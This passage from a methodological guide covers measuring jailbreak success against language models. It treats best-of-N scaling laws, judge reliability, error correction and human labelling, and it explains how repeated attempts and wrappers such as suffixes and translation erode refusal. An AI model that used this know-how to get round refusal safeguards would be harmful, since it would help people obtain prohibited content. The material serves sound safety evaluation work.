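| Bare ASR | 2.0% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 98.2% |
| Wrapped ASR | 20.0% | 89.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Difference in points | 18.0 | 71.0 | 36.4 | 1.8 |

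At 200 attempts the wrapper seems to have almost no effect, because even without it the model complies at least once with nearly every request. A tester should therefore compare results with and without the wrapper at several budgets, including a single attempt.

This doesn't require a new experiment for each budget. If a tester records $m$ independent attempts on a request and $c$ of them succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in $B\le m$ attempts is

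$$1-\binom{m-c}{B}\Big/\binom{m}{B}$$

A tester can use the results of $m$ attempts to estimate the chance of at least one success in a smaller budget of $B$ attempts. The estimate is one minus the share of all possible selections of $B$ attempts from the $m$ that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for a budget of 5 is 44.7%. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021 for models that write code. It needs all $m$ attempts, so the tester can't stop at the first success.

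Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who reports a new attack's best-of-$K$ rate to show that it exceeds the rate from $K$ samples of the bare prompt at a high temperature. They suggest random changes to the prompt as an even stronger baseline. Those are good baselines for deciding whether an attack is worth using, but measuring how much refusal is lost requires sampling the attack and the bare prompt at the same temperature.

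### Requests of unequal difficulty

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. With one response per request, a science-fiction template succeeded on 32% of requests, as scored by the rubric judge. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses. They then allowed the template five responses and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, with at most five rounds. The template's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. Fewer searches also mean fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not account for the whole reversal.

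The template gains less from repeated attempts than the formula predicts. If each attempt had a 32% chance of success on every request, five attempts would succeed on $1-0.68^5$, or 85%, of requests instead of 66%. There were only 50 requests, so chance may explain some of the gap, but there would also be a gap in this direction if some requests were harder to break than others.

Let request $i$ break with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $n$ requests. Then

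$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR@}B]=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^B\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^B$$

The inequality holds because $(1-p)^B$ is a convex function of $p$, so its average is at least its value at the average $p$. The easy requests break early, and further attempts on them add nothing to the ASR. The remaining requests are harder than average, so each additional attempt breaks fewer of them. In an extreme case, half the requests break on 2% of attempts and the other half never break, which gives an average of 1%. After 392 attempts per request, about 50% of the requests have broken, compared with 98% if every request broke on 1% of attempts.

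### The Beta-Binomial law

To predict the growth, a tester needs to know how difficulty varies across requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe it with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. They call their method SABER. The density of requests with success probability $p$ is

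$$f(p)\propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that set the shape. The average chance of success is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the density rises steeply towards $p=0$, so many requests almost never break.

Consider the requests that survive the first attempt. A request survives with probability $1-p$, so the density among the survivors is $f(p)$ times $1-p$. This is another Beta distribution, with $\beta+1$ in place of $\beta$. After $j$ failed attempts it has $\beta+j$, and the average chance of success on the next attempt is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+j)$. The share of requests still unbroken after $B$ attempts is the product of the survival rates:

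$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}B=\prod_{j=0}^{B-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,\frac{\Gamma(\beta+B)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+B)}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,B^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, and the approximation holds for large $B$. The name Beta-Binomial refers to the distribution of the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts.

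Feng and colleagues use $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$ in their simulations. With these values, 9.1% of requests ($0.4/4.4$) break on the first attempt, and 7.4% of the remaining requests ($0.4/5.4$) break on the second. After 100 failures, the next attempt breaks only 0.4% of those left. The table compares this with a set of requests that each have a 9.1% chance of breaking on every attempt.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
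|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, unequal requests | 9.1% | 40.7% | 73.6% | 89.4% |
| ASR, identical requests | 9.1% | 61.4% | 99.99% | 100% |

(The large-$B$ approximation gives 73.2% at 100 attempts, so it is already close.)

With many attempts, $\alpha$ controls how fast the share of unbroken requests falls. Ten times as many attempts multiply that share by $10^{-\alpha}$, which is about 0.4 here. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the decline slower because more requests have a near-zero chance of breaking on any one attempt. One passage in the paper links a small $\alpha$ to rapid growth, which contradicts the paper's own formula.

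The second row of the table also applies to the unequal requests if an attacker doesn't care which harmful answer comes back and picks a new request at random for every attempt. Each attempt then has the average chance of success, 9.1%, so 100 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer. An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request has a lower chance on each attempt if that request is a hard one.

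### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

SABER starts with a modest number of attempts $b$ on every request and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. It then extrapolates from the measured ASR@b:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}B}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}b)\Big(\frac{b}{B}\Big)^{\hat\alpha}$$

In the worked example, the attack has still failed on 26.4% of requests after 100 attempts. Multiplying this by $0.1^{0.4}$ leaves 10.5%, so the predicted ASR at 1,000 attempts is 89.5%. The exact law gives 89.4%.

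Feng and colleagues tested their predictions on real data, using 159 of HarmBench's standard requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, they collected 10,000 attempts per request to measure the ASR at 1,000 attempts accurately. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random for each request, used them to predict that ASR, and repeated this five times.

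The comparison method puts each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^B$ and averages the results. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never break, although a request that breaks 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of surviving that long. These are four of the results for GPT-4.1-mini, in per cent:

| Attack | Judge | Measured at 1,000 | Comparison method | SABER |
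|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated suffixes | HarmBench classifier | 75.2 | 63.4 | 74.3 |
| Random changes to letters | HarmBench classifier | 92.6 | 77.2 | 89.4 |
| Random changes to letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6 | 67.0 | 82.5 |
| Rewriting by a trained model | HarmBench classifier | 100.0 | 97.5 | 99.7 |

SABER was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points over all 12 combinations, and the comparison method by 12.04. The introduction of the February 2026 version gives SABER's average error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 errors in the results.

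This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, though several of the combinations were already close to 100%, which left little room for error. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, a tendency Feng and colleagues acknowledge. In a safety test, low predictions make the target look more robust than it is.

The fitted curves also show why attack rankings change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the fits imply a single-attempt rate of about 27% for the generated suffixes and 15% for the random changes. But $\alpha$ is 0.16 for the suffixes and 0.37 for the random changes, so retrying helps the random changes much more, and they were ahead by the 15th attempt.

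Feng and colleagues also used the law in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a 95% success rate. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts for three combinations, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These estimates are useful, but no measured number was more than two and a half times the starting budget.

A tester with a limited number of calls has to choose between more requests and more attempts on each. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts and the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ used above, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most stable with about 1,000 requests and 10 attempts each. Few public request sets are that large. On HarmBench, the average error rose only from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80, and reached 2.9 with 40.

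### Independence, adaptation and requests that never break

The Beta distribution is mathematically convenient, but the difficulty of requests need not follow it. Feng and colleagues checked the fit and found that nine of the 12 combinations passed at the usual 5% level. The other three had more requests near 0% or 100% than the fitted curve allows, or results near the borderline. SABER still works when the fit is poor, but less well. Its average error comes to 2.9 points for those three, against 1.2 for the nine that passed, and the largest single error, 6 points, was among the three.

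Feng and colleagues drew independent samples by design, so the test can't show whether an attacker's attempts are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption when each call starts a new conversation and the attack generates its prompts at random. The assumption fails completely when an attacker repeats an unchanged prompt at temperature 0, since the model should return nearly the same response every time. It also fails when the target has access to earlier refusals or the company suspends the account. In a fixed list of wrappers, each wrapper has its own chance of success on each request, so the law can't predict what a 13th wrapper would add to a list of 12.

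Adaptive attacks violate the assumption in another way. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, so a forecast based on early attempts would be too low. But if every new prompt is a small revision of the last one, an attacker who starts badly may use up the whole budget without success. The SABER test included no adaptation of this kind. One of its attacks rewrites requests, but it generates each rewrite without access to the target's earlier responses.

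The law also implies that every request breaks eventually, because a Beta distribution puts no requests at exactly $p=0$. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for a share $\pi$ of requests that never break:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}B\approx(1-\pi)\Big(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}B^{-\alpha}\Big)$$

The ASR then levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of approaching 100%. If 20% of requests never succeed and the rest follow the worked example, the ASR at 1,000 attempts is about 71% instead of 89%.

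A small budget gives little information about $\pi$. In the worked example without any unbreakable requests, 26% of requests are still refused after 100 attempts, and a tester who sees only those 100 refusals can't tell a very hard request from an impossible one. Ignoring unbreakable requests would tend to make predictions too high, but the predictions in the SABER test were mostly too low. This is mild evidence that unbreakable requests were not the main source of error in these 12 combinations, though that may not hold for newer models or stronger defences.

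### Polynomial and exponential growth

Under the Beta-Binomial law, the share of unbroken requests falls as a power of $B$. When all requests are alike, it falls exponentially, which is much faster. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, connect the two cases by looking only at the safest requests.

Let $q=1-p$ be the chance of a safe response on one attempt, and let $\hat q$ be the highest value that $q$ approaches anywhere in the population of requests. They assume that the share of requests with $q\ge\hat q(1-\varepsilon)$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\nu}$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. For large $B$ it follows that

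$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}B\approx C\,e^{-\mu B}\,B^{-\nu},\qquad \mu=-\ln\hat q$$

where $C$ is a constant. If some requests come arbitrarily close to never failing, then $\hat q=1$ and $\mu=0$, and only the power of $B$ remains. If even the safest requests fail at some minimum rate, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential soon dominates. With $\hat q=0.9$, for instance, at most 0.5% of requests survive 50 attempts.

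SABER's law fits this formula exactly. A Beta distribution always includes requests with $p$ arbitrarily close to 0, so $\mu=0$. The other terms also match, with $\nu=\alpha$ and the same constant, $\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)/\Gamma(\beta)$. The two papers therefore differ only on attacks so strong that no request has $p$ close to 0.

Halder and colleagues report such a case in Llama-3.2-3B. With no attack, most AdvBench requests almost never broke the model, and $\hat q$ was 1. With an optimised suffix, $\hat q$ fell to about 0.9 and the growth became much closer to exponential. They found similar changes in other Llama and OLMo models with up to 70 billion parameters, using suffixes and machine-written prompts. Longer injected text generally increased both $\mu$ and $\nu$. One of OpenAI's GPT models, which the paper names inconsistently, stayed close to polynomial growth under attack.

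They suggest that the difference reflects how strong the attack is relative to the language model. They support this with a theoretical model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the injected text acts like a magnetic field. The theoretical model produces both kinds of growth, but it matches the language models only qualitatively. The argument about the safest requests doesn't depend on this theoretical model.

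The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart in real data. Over a limited range of budgets, a steep power law can look much like an exponential, and the plots become unreliable once only about 0.1% of the unbroken share remains. A finite test set adds to the difficulty because, if every request in it can break, the hardest one eventually accounts for most of the unbroken share, which then shrinks exponentially whatever the wider population looks like. A list of 159 requests can therefore support a claim about polynomial growth only over the budgets measured.

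Within that range, the shape of the curve is still informative. A tester can plot the unbroken share against $B$ on log-log axes, once for bare prompts and once for wrapped ones. Polynomial growth in ASR gives a straight line, exponential growth bends the line downwards, and requests that never break make the curve level off. If the bare line is straight and the wrapped one bends downwards, the wrapper has weakened refusal even on the requests the model refused most reliably.

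## Deciding whether a response is a failure of refusal

Whether an attack counts as successful depends on what the judge looks for. A model that doesn't refuse may produce nothing prohibited, and prohibited content may be useless to the person who asked for it. Many papers don't distinguish between failing to refuse, producing prohibited content and producing prohibited content that is useful. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria that seven jailbreak studies used. One study counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, and two asked whether the response answered the request. The rest used harmfulness scores, a company's safety policy or a combination of criteria.

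Take the request for help with petty vandalism again, and suppose that the policy prohibits encouraging vandalism as well as helping with it.

| Response | Not refused | Prohibited content | Useful for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brief apology and nothing else | No | No | No |
| A translation of the request | Yes | No | No |
| A speech in praise of vandals, with no advice | Yes | Yes | No |
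| Specific, workable advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An apology followed by the same advice | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

In the last row the model apologises and then complies, so a judge that looks only for the apology would record a refusal.

### Testing the gate or testing for harm

A test of the refusal gate should count a response as a failure if the model attempted the request, however poorly. If a model tries to help a vandal and gives bad advice, the gate has failed, though little harm follows. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) labelled responses on this principle in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful if the model had tried to comply.

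A test of harm should measure whether the response would be useful to someone trying to carry out the request. For some requests, as Nguyen and colleagues note, the text itself is the harm. An abusive message can hurt its recipient without being accurate, so "useful" needs a separate definition for each kind of request.

The two tests can give quite different results because wrappers often make answers worse. Souly, Lu and colleagues, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested this on Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests because its developers trained its refusals away, so any change in the quality of its answers must come from something other than refusal. The researchers applied 37 wrappers and attacks to 313 requests. The wrappers and attacks that most reduced refusals in three safety-trained models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's score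 on 171 harmless exam questions.

Part of this pattern may come from the measurement. The researchers used keyword matching to measure how often the safety-trained models refused, and a garbled response contains no refusal phrases. A wrapper that only confused a model would therefore appear to make it both more willing and less capable. The Dolphin result is still good evidence that many wrappers damage answers, whether or not they reduce refusal.

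If a wrapper gets a model to attempt 60% of requests but makes half of those attempts useless, a judge that counts only useful answers would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%. That may be the right measure of harm, but it is half the rate at which refusal failed. Counting every response without a refusal phrase overstates that rate, because it counts confused responses as compliance.

Three labels work better than two for a test of the gate: the model refused, attempted the request, or did neither. A response that declines the harmful part and offers something safe instead, as safe-completion training encourages, counts as a refusal. "Neither" is similar to Wei and colleagues' "unclear" label and includes incoherent text and translations of the request. The tester should report these responses separately, because they lower the refusal rate without showing that the model was willing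 to help.

### Keyword lists, classifiers, prompted judges and rubrics

The oldest automated judge is a list of refusal phrases. If a response contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. The method takes almost no compute, and anyone with the list can repeat it exactly, but it doesn't distinguish answers from nonsense, and it misses refusals that use phrases not on the list.

HarmBench's classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on labelled examples. It reads a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the response shows that behaviour. General moderation classifiers only estimate whether a text is harmful, so they can flag a hateful response that doesn't answer the request and miss a dangerous one written in neutral language.

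A prompted judge is a general chat model with written grading instructions. Testers can change its criterion by editing these instructions, which makes the judge flexible but also sensitive to wording. Testers also decide what the judge reads. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes an evaluation where the judge receives the prompt and the final response but not the model's reasoning. A model that works out a harmful answer in its reasoning and then refuses would pass this evaluation.

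A rubric replaces the single verdict with several narrower questions. In StrongREJECT's, the judge decides whether the model refused ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the response is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{s-1}{4}+\frac{c-1}{4}\Big)=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Suppose a model answers the vandalism request with fairly specific advice ($s=4$) that is neither convincing nor unconvincing ($c=3$). The score is $(4+3-2)/8=0.625$. The same ratings with a refusal would give 0. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, so this response counts as one. A response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and does not count, but one more point on either rating would make it a success. Under the rubric, the judge should choose the higher rating when unsure.

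Souly and colleagues considered ten features for their rubric, such as "articulate" and "comprehensive", and kept the two that best predicted their own scores on a small set of responses. They then checked the rubric against five hired labellers, who rated 1,361 responses for how far the jailbreak had succeeded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric's scores were on average 0.012 higher than the labellers' ratings. Scores from HarmBench's classifier were 0.013 higher, those from keyword matching were 0.484 higher, and those from OpenAI's moderation service were 0.161 lower.

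These figures support the rubric as a measure of usefulness, which is what the labellers rated, but it is less suitable for testing the gate. Under its instructions, the judge marks a response as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant or no specific help. A response that only translates the request therefore gets $r=1$, although the model didn't decline. A tester who used $r$ to compute a refusal rate would count every confused response as a refusal and underestimate how much refusal the wrapper removed.

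### How far judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success rate of translation wrappers ranged from 2.7% to 96.0%, depending on how responses were scored. They translated 50 requests into four languages, sent them to three models and translated the responses back into English. Out of 150 combinations of request and model, keyword matching counted 144 successes, a trained classifier 94 (62.7%) and a model using StrongREJECT's rubric 4. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model had taken translation to be the task.

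The rubric judge isn't always the strictest of the three. For a science-fiction template, it recorded 56 successes in 150 cases, while the classifier recorded none. The researchers didn't check the rubric judge against human labels, so the experiment can't show which verdicts were right. The judges also differed in how they chose among several responses to the same request, which may explain some of the gap.

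Human labels make it possible to count a judge's errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 responses, each labelled by three people, and took the majority label as correct. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The last two columns below are calculated from Gao's figures, which imply that about 270 of the responses were harmful.

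| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmless responses flagged | All responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

Human labelers marked 45% of the responses as harmful. The success rate for the same responses would range from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The two Qwen judges have the highest precision but the least accurate estimates of the success rate, because they rarely flag anything.

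This comparison favours the classifier, since HarmBench's developers made the set to validate that classifier. The prompted judges were small models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a larger model with better instructions might have much higher recall. The framing of a response can also mislead both model and human judges.

Schwinn and colleagues report much worse results for classifiers. They collected 6,642 responses from four open models that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged. People then rated each response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but swaps the percentages. If the counts are right, about 78% of the flagged responses were false alarms. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier, were on average only slightly more accurate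 than random guessing.

That result applies to difficult cases. Most of the easy ones, such as plain refusals, had dropped out because the first judge didn't flag them. A judge can be close to chance on the remaining cases and still be accurate across a whole test. For example, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the main judge agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses sampled across the experimental conditions, and all five disagreements were false alarms.

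Combining several judges doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For some requests in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

The broadest recent comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026), ran six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses, JailbreakQR (400 responses) and JailMeter-Eva (330). JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, did best on both. It was 92.3% accurate on the first set and 95.2% on the second, and it wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the unsuccessful responses as successful. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%, followed by HarmBench's classifier. The prompted judges from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, which each give one overall verdict,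 did noticeably worse.

Accuracy can make a poor evaluator look good on the second set, because only 73 of its responses are successes. An evaluator that flagged no responses would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge reached 85.5% accuracy, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes.

Mu lists several limits. Both sets are in English, and each comes from researchers who also built one of the six evaluators. Huang and colleagues, for example, created JailMeter-Eva and counted a response as a success only if it was complete, clear and on topic. Their own evaluator applies much the same standards. They reported that it was 97.27% accurate on this set, but in Mu's comparison it scored no higher than JADES's 95.2%, possibly because Mu used the same general model for all five evaluators that need one. Using the same model makes the methods easier to compare, but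 a tester who runs an evaluator with its original model may get a different result.

JailbreakQR counts a partial success as a success, whereas JailMeter-Eva counts an incomplete answer as a failed attack. The first rule is closer to the right one for testing learned refusal. Neither dataset measures how often a judge confuses a refusal with a misunderstanding, which is the information such a test most needs.

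### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often the judge errs, the observed ASR can be corrected. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of gate failures. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, which is the same as recall. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of other responses that it flags. Flagged responses come from both groups, so as Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected ASR with one attempt per request is

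$$A=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Collecting the terms in $\alpha$ gives $A=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$, and therefore

$$\alpha=\frac{A-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with the error rates estimated from human-labelled responses. The correction requires a judge that does better than guessing ($\mathrm{TPR}>\mathrm{FPR}$), as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

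Take a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 that flags 18% of wrapped responses. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.18-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=\frac{0.13}{0.85}\approx 15\%$$

Now suppose that the judge flags 2% of the bare responses. The same formula gives a failure rate of $(0.02-0.05)/0.85$, or about $-3.5\%$, which is impossible because a rate can't be negative. A judge that flags 5% of harmless responses should flag about 5% even if the model never fails. With 200 bare prompts, that would be about 10 false alarms, and the chance of seeing four or fewer is about 3%. The judge's FPR on bare prompts is therefore probably below 5%.

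The false positive rate is plausibly lower on bare prompts than on wrapped ones, because most bare responses are plain refusals, which are easy to judge, while wrapped ones include stories, odd formats and half-answers. If the false positive rate on bare prompts is 1% and the true positive rate is still 90%, the corrected failure rate on bare prompts is about 1.1%.

The choice of error rates can determine whether the correction raises or lowers the observed difference between the two conditions. Using the same rates for both always divides the difference by $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, which here raises it from 16 to 18.8 points. Using separate rates lowers it to about 14.2. A tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for bare and wrapped prompts, and preferably for each class of wrapper.

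Different target models raise the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both fail on 50% of requests, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured ASR could still be 46% for one system (with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16) and 60% for the other (with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30). They cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) accordingly notes that reusing error rates across models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them.

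According to the same paper, the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. For Gao's weakest judge they differ by only about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by roughly 19 points, which is too much for the correction to make that judge's results reliable.

The denominators of reported error rates also need checking. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge had a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% on 270 human-labelled responses. It calculated these rates by dividing the 10 false positives and 26 false negatives by all 270 responses. The false positive rate should be a share of the safe responses only. There were about 75 of these, given the reported precision of 94.4%, so the correct rate is about 13%. The false negative rate is also about 13%, because there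 were about 195 unsafe responses.

Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction and multiply the observed ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the failures the judge missed, so it works tolerably for a judge with high recall. For Gao's Qwen2.5-7B judge, it would change an observed ASR of 8.4% to 7.9%, when the true ASR was 45%. Precision also depends on how common failures are. With the same TPR and FPR, the judge in the worked example has a precision of about 77% when 15% of responses are failures, but only 15% when 1% are. A precision measured on wrapped prompts therefore can't be used for bare ones.

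With bare prompts, a judge may also flag no responses at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service agents, argues that a measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels, because a judge that misses every failure of a certain kind would also report 0%. Zero flags in 200 responses would be reassuring if, for example, human labels showed that the judge catches 90% of failures in this condition.

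### False positives over many attempts

False positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If no attempt really succeeds and the judge wrongly flags each response independently with probability $f$, the expected ASR@B is $1-(1-f)^B$. With $f=1\%$, the judge wrongly counts about 11% of requests as broken after 12 attempts and about 63% after 100. We therefore can't tell from the curve of ASR against budget alone whether the model sometimes fails to refuse or the judge is making errors.

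Assuming that errors are independent is probably too pessimistic. If a request's topic triggers false positives, the judge may flag every response to that request and make few errors elsewhere. In the extreme case, all the errors fall on 1% of requests and the ASR stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. With a real judge, the ASR presumably falls between 1% and 63%, and the tester can find out where only by checking the verdicts for whole requests. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that when a judge selects the best of several responses, evidence that it is accurate on single responses isn't enough. The tester also can't adjust ASR@B by putting the TPR and FPR for single responses into the correction formula, which would need error rates per request.

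Schwinn and colleagues found that false alarms distort comparisons between attacks. On Gemma-3-1B, randomly varying the prompt, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest after they multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are real failures and the errors are independent, one flagged response gives a 22% chance that the model has failed at least once, while ten give about 92%.

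A more reliable method is to have a person read the flagged responses for each request until they find a real failure. This works only if the attack continued after the first flag. If the attack stopped there and the flag was a false alarm, the tester misses any real failure that later attempts would have produced.

### Labelling responses by hand

A tester needs human labels to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, and drawing the sample is the hardest part. Suppose a test has 2,400 wrapped responses and the judge flags 432 of them (18%) as failures. The tester has people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses. They confirm 77 of the flagged responses as failures and find 2 failures among the unflagged ones. Pooling the 200 labels gives a TPR of $77/79$, or 97%, and an FPR of $23/121$, or 19%. Both estimates are badly wrong because flagged responses make up half the sample but only 18%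 of the test.

Each group should be weighted by its actual size. The flagged group then contains about $0.77\times 432\approx 333$ failures and the unflagged group about $0.02\times 1{,}968\approx 39$. The total of 372 gives a true failure rate of 15.5%, a TPR of $333/372$, or 89%, and an FPR of $99/2{,}028$, or 5%. The two missed failures represent 39 after weighting, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate noticeably. Most extra labelling should therefore go to unflagged responses.

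The whole procedure can run as follows.

1. Before anyone reads a response, write down what counts as refused, attempted and neither, with a rule for partial answers. If the test also covers harm, add a separate rating for usefulness.
2. Draw the sample at random within each condition, separately for flagged and unflagged responses. Include bare prompts and every class of wrapper. If the judge flags only a few bare responses, label them all.
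3. Show labellers the base request and the full response, and hide the wrapper, the name of the model and the judge's verdict. Decode or translate the response first if necessary. Some responses will still reveal the wrapper, for example by staying in character.
4. Train the labellers and test them on examples with known answers. Schwinn and colleagues required hired labellers to pass a quiz of ten examples, then reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.
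5. Have at least two people label each response independently, and let a third settle disagreements.
6. Report the raw agreement as well as Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa says little when nearly all labels are the same. Two people who each mark a random 2% of bare responses as failures would agree 96% of the time, with a kappa of about zero.
7. Warn labellers about the content in advance and let them stop at any time.
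8. Store every label next to the judge's verdict on the same response. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the researchers drew 300 responses for human review but had stored the main judge's individual verdicts for only 97 of them.

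## Estimating and reporting the loss of refusal

Once the judge has labelled the responses, each base request has one verdict for the bare prompt and another for the wrapped one. Take an invented test with 200 held-out harmful requests and one call per condition, where the model either refuses or attempts an answer every time. It refuses 196 of the bare prompts and 164 of the wrapped ones. The two totals are enough to calculate the loss of refusal, but its uncertainty depends on how the verdicts pair up:

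| | Refused when wrapped | Answered when wrapped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when bare | 162 | 34 | 196 |
| Answered when bare | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

### The loss and its interval

Give request $i$ a score $d_i$ of 1 if the model refused it bare and answered it wrapped, $-1$ if it did the reverse, and 0 if nothing changed. The loss of refusal is the average score:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i=\frac{34-2}{200}=0.16$$

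That is 16 percentage points, the same as 98% minus 82%. Another 200 requests from the same population would give a slightly different loss, and the standard error estimates how much it would typically vary. The squared score is 1 for the 36 requests that changed and 0 for the rest, so

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2-\hat\Delta^2\Big)}=\sqrt{\frac{0.18-0.0256}{200}}\approx 0.0278$$

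The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 10.6 to 21.4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for one model under two conditions. Miller divides by $n-1$ instead of the $n$ in the formula above, which gives 10.5 to 21.5. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 requests.

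Pairing hardly narrows the interval here. Treating the two conditions as separate samples would give 10.3 to 21.7. Pairing helps when the same requests tend to fail in both conditions, but only four requests failed in the bare condition, so there is little overlap. It helps more in comparisons between two wrappers or two models, where the same requests often fail in both. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores halves the variance of the difference if both sets of scores have the same variance.

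Sampling several responses per request also reduces the noise. Miller calculates that if difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second response cuts the variance by a third and four responses cut it by half. More responses can't cut it by more than two thirds in this case, because the choice of requests still varies. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled experiments that combine pairing with averaging can detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

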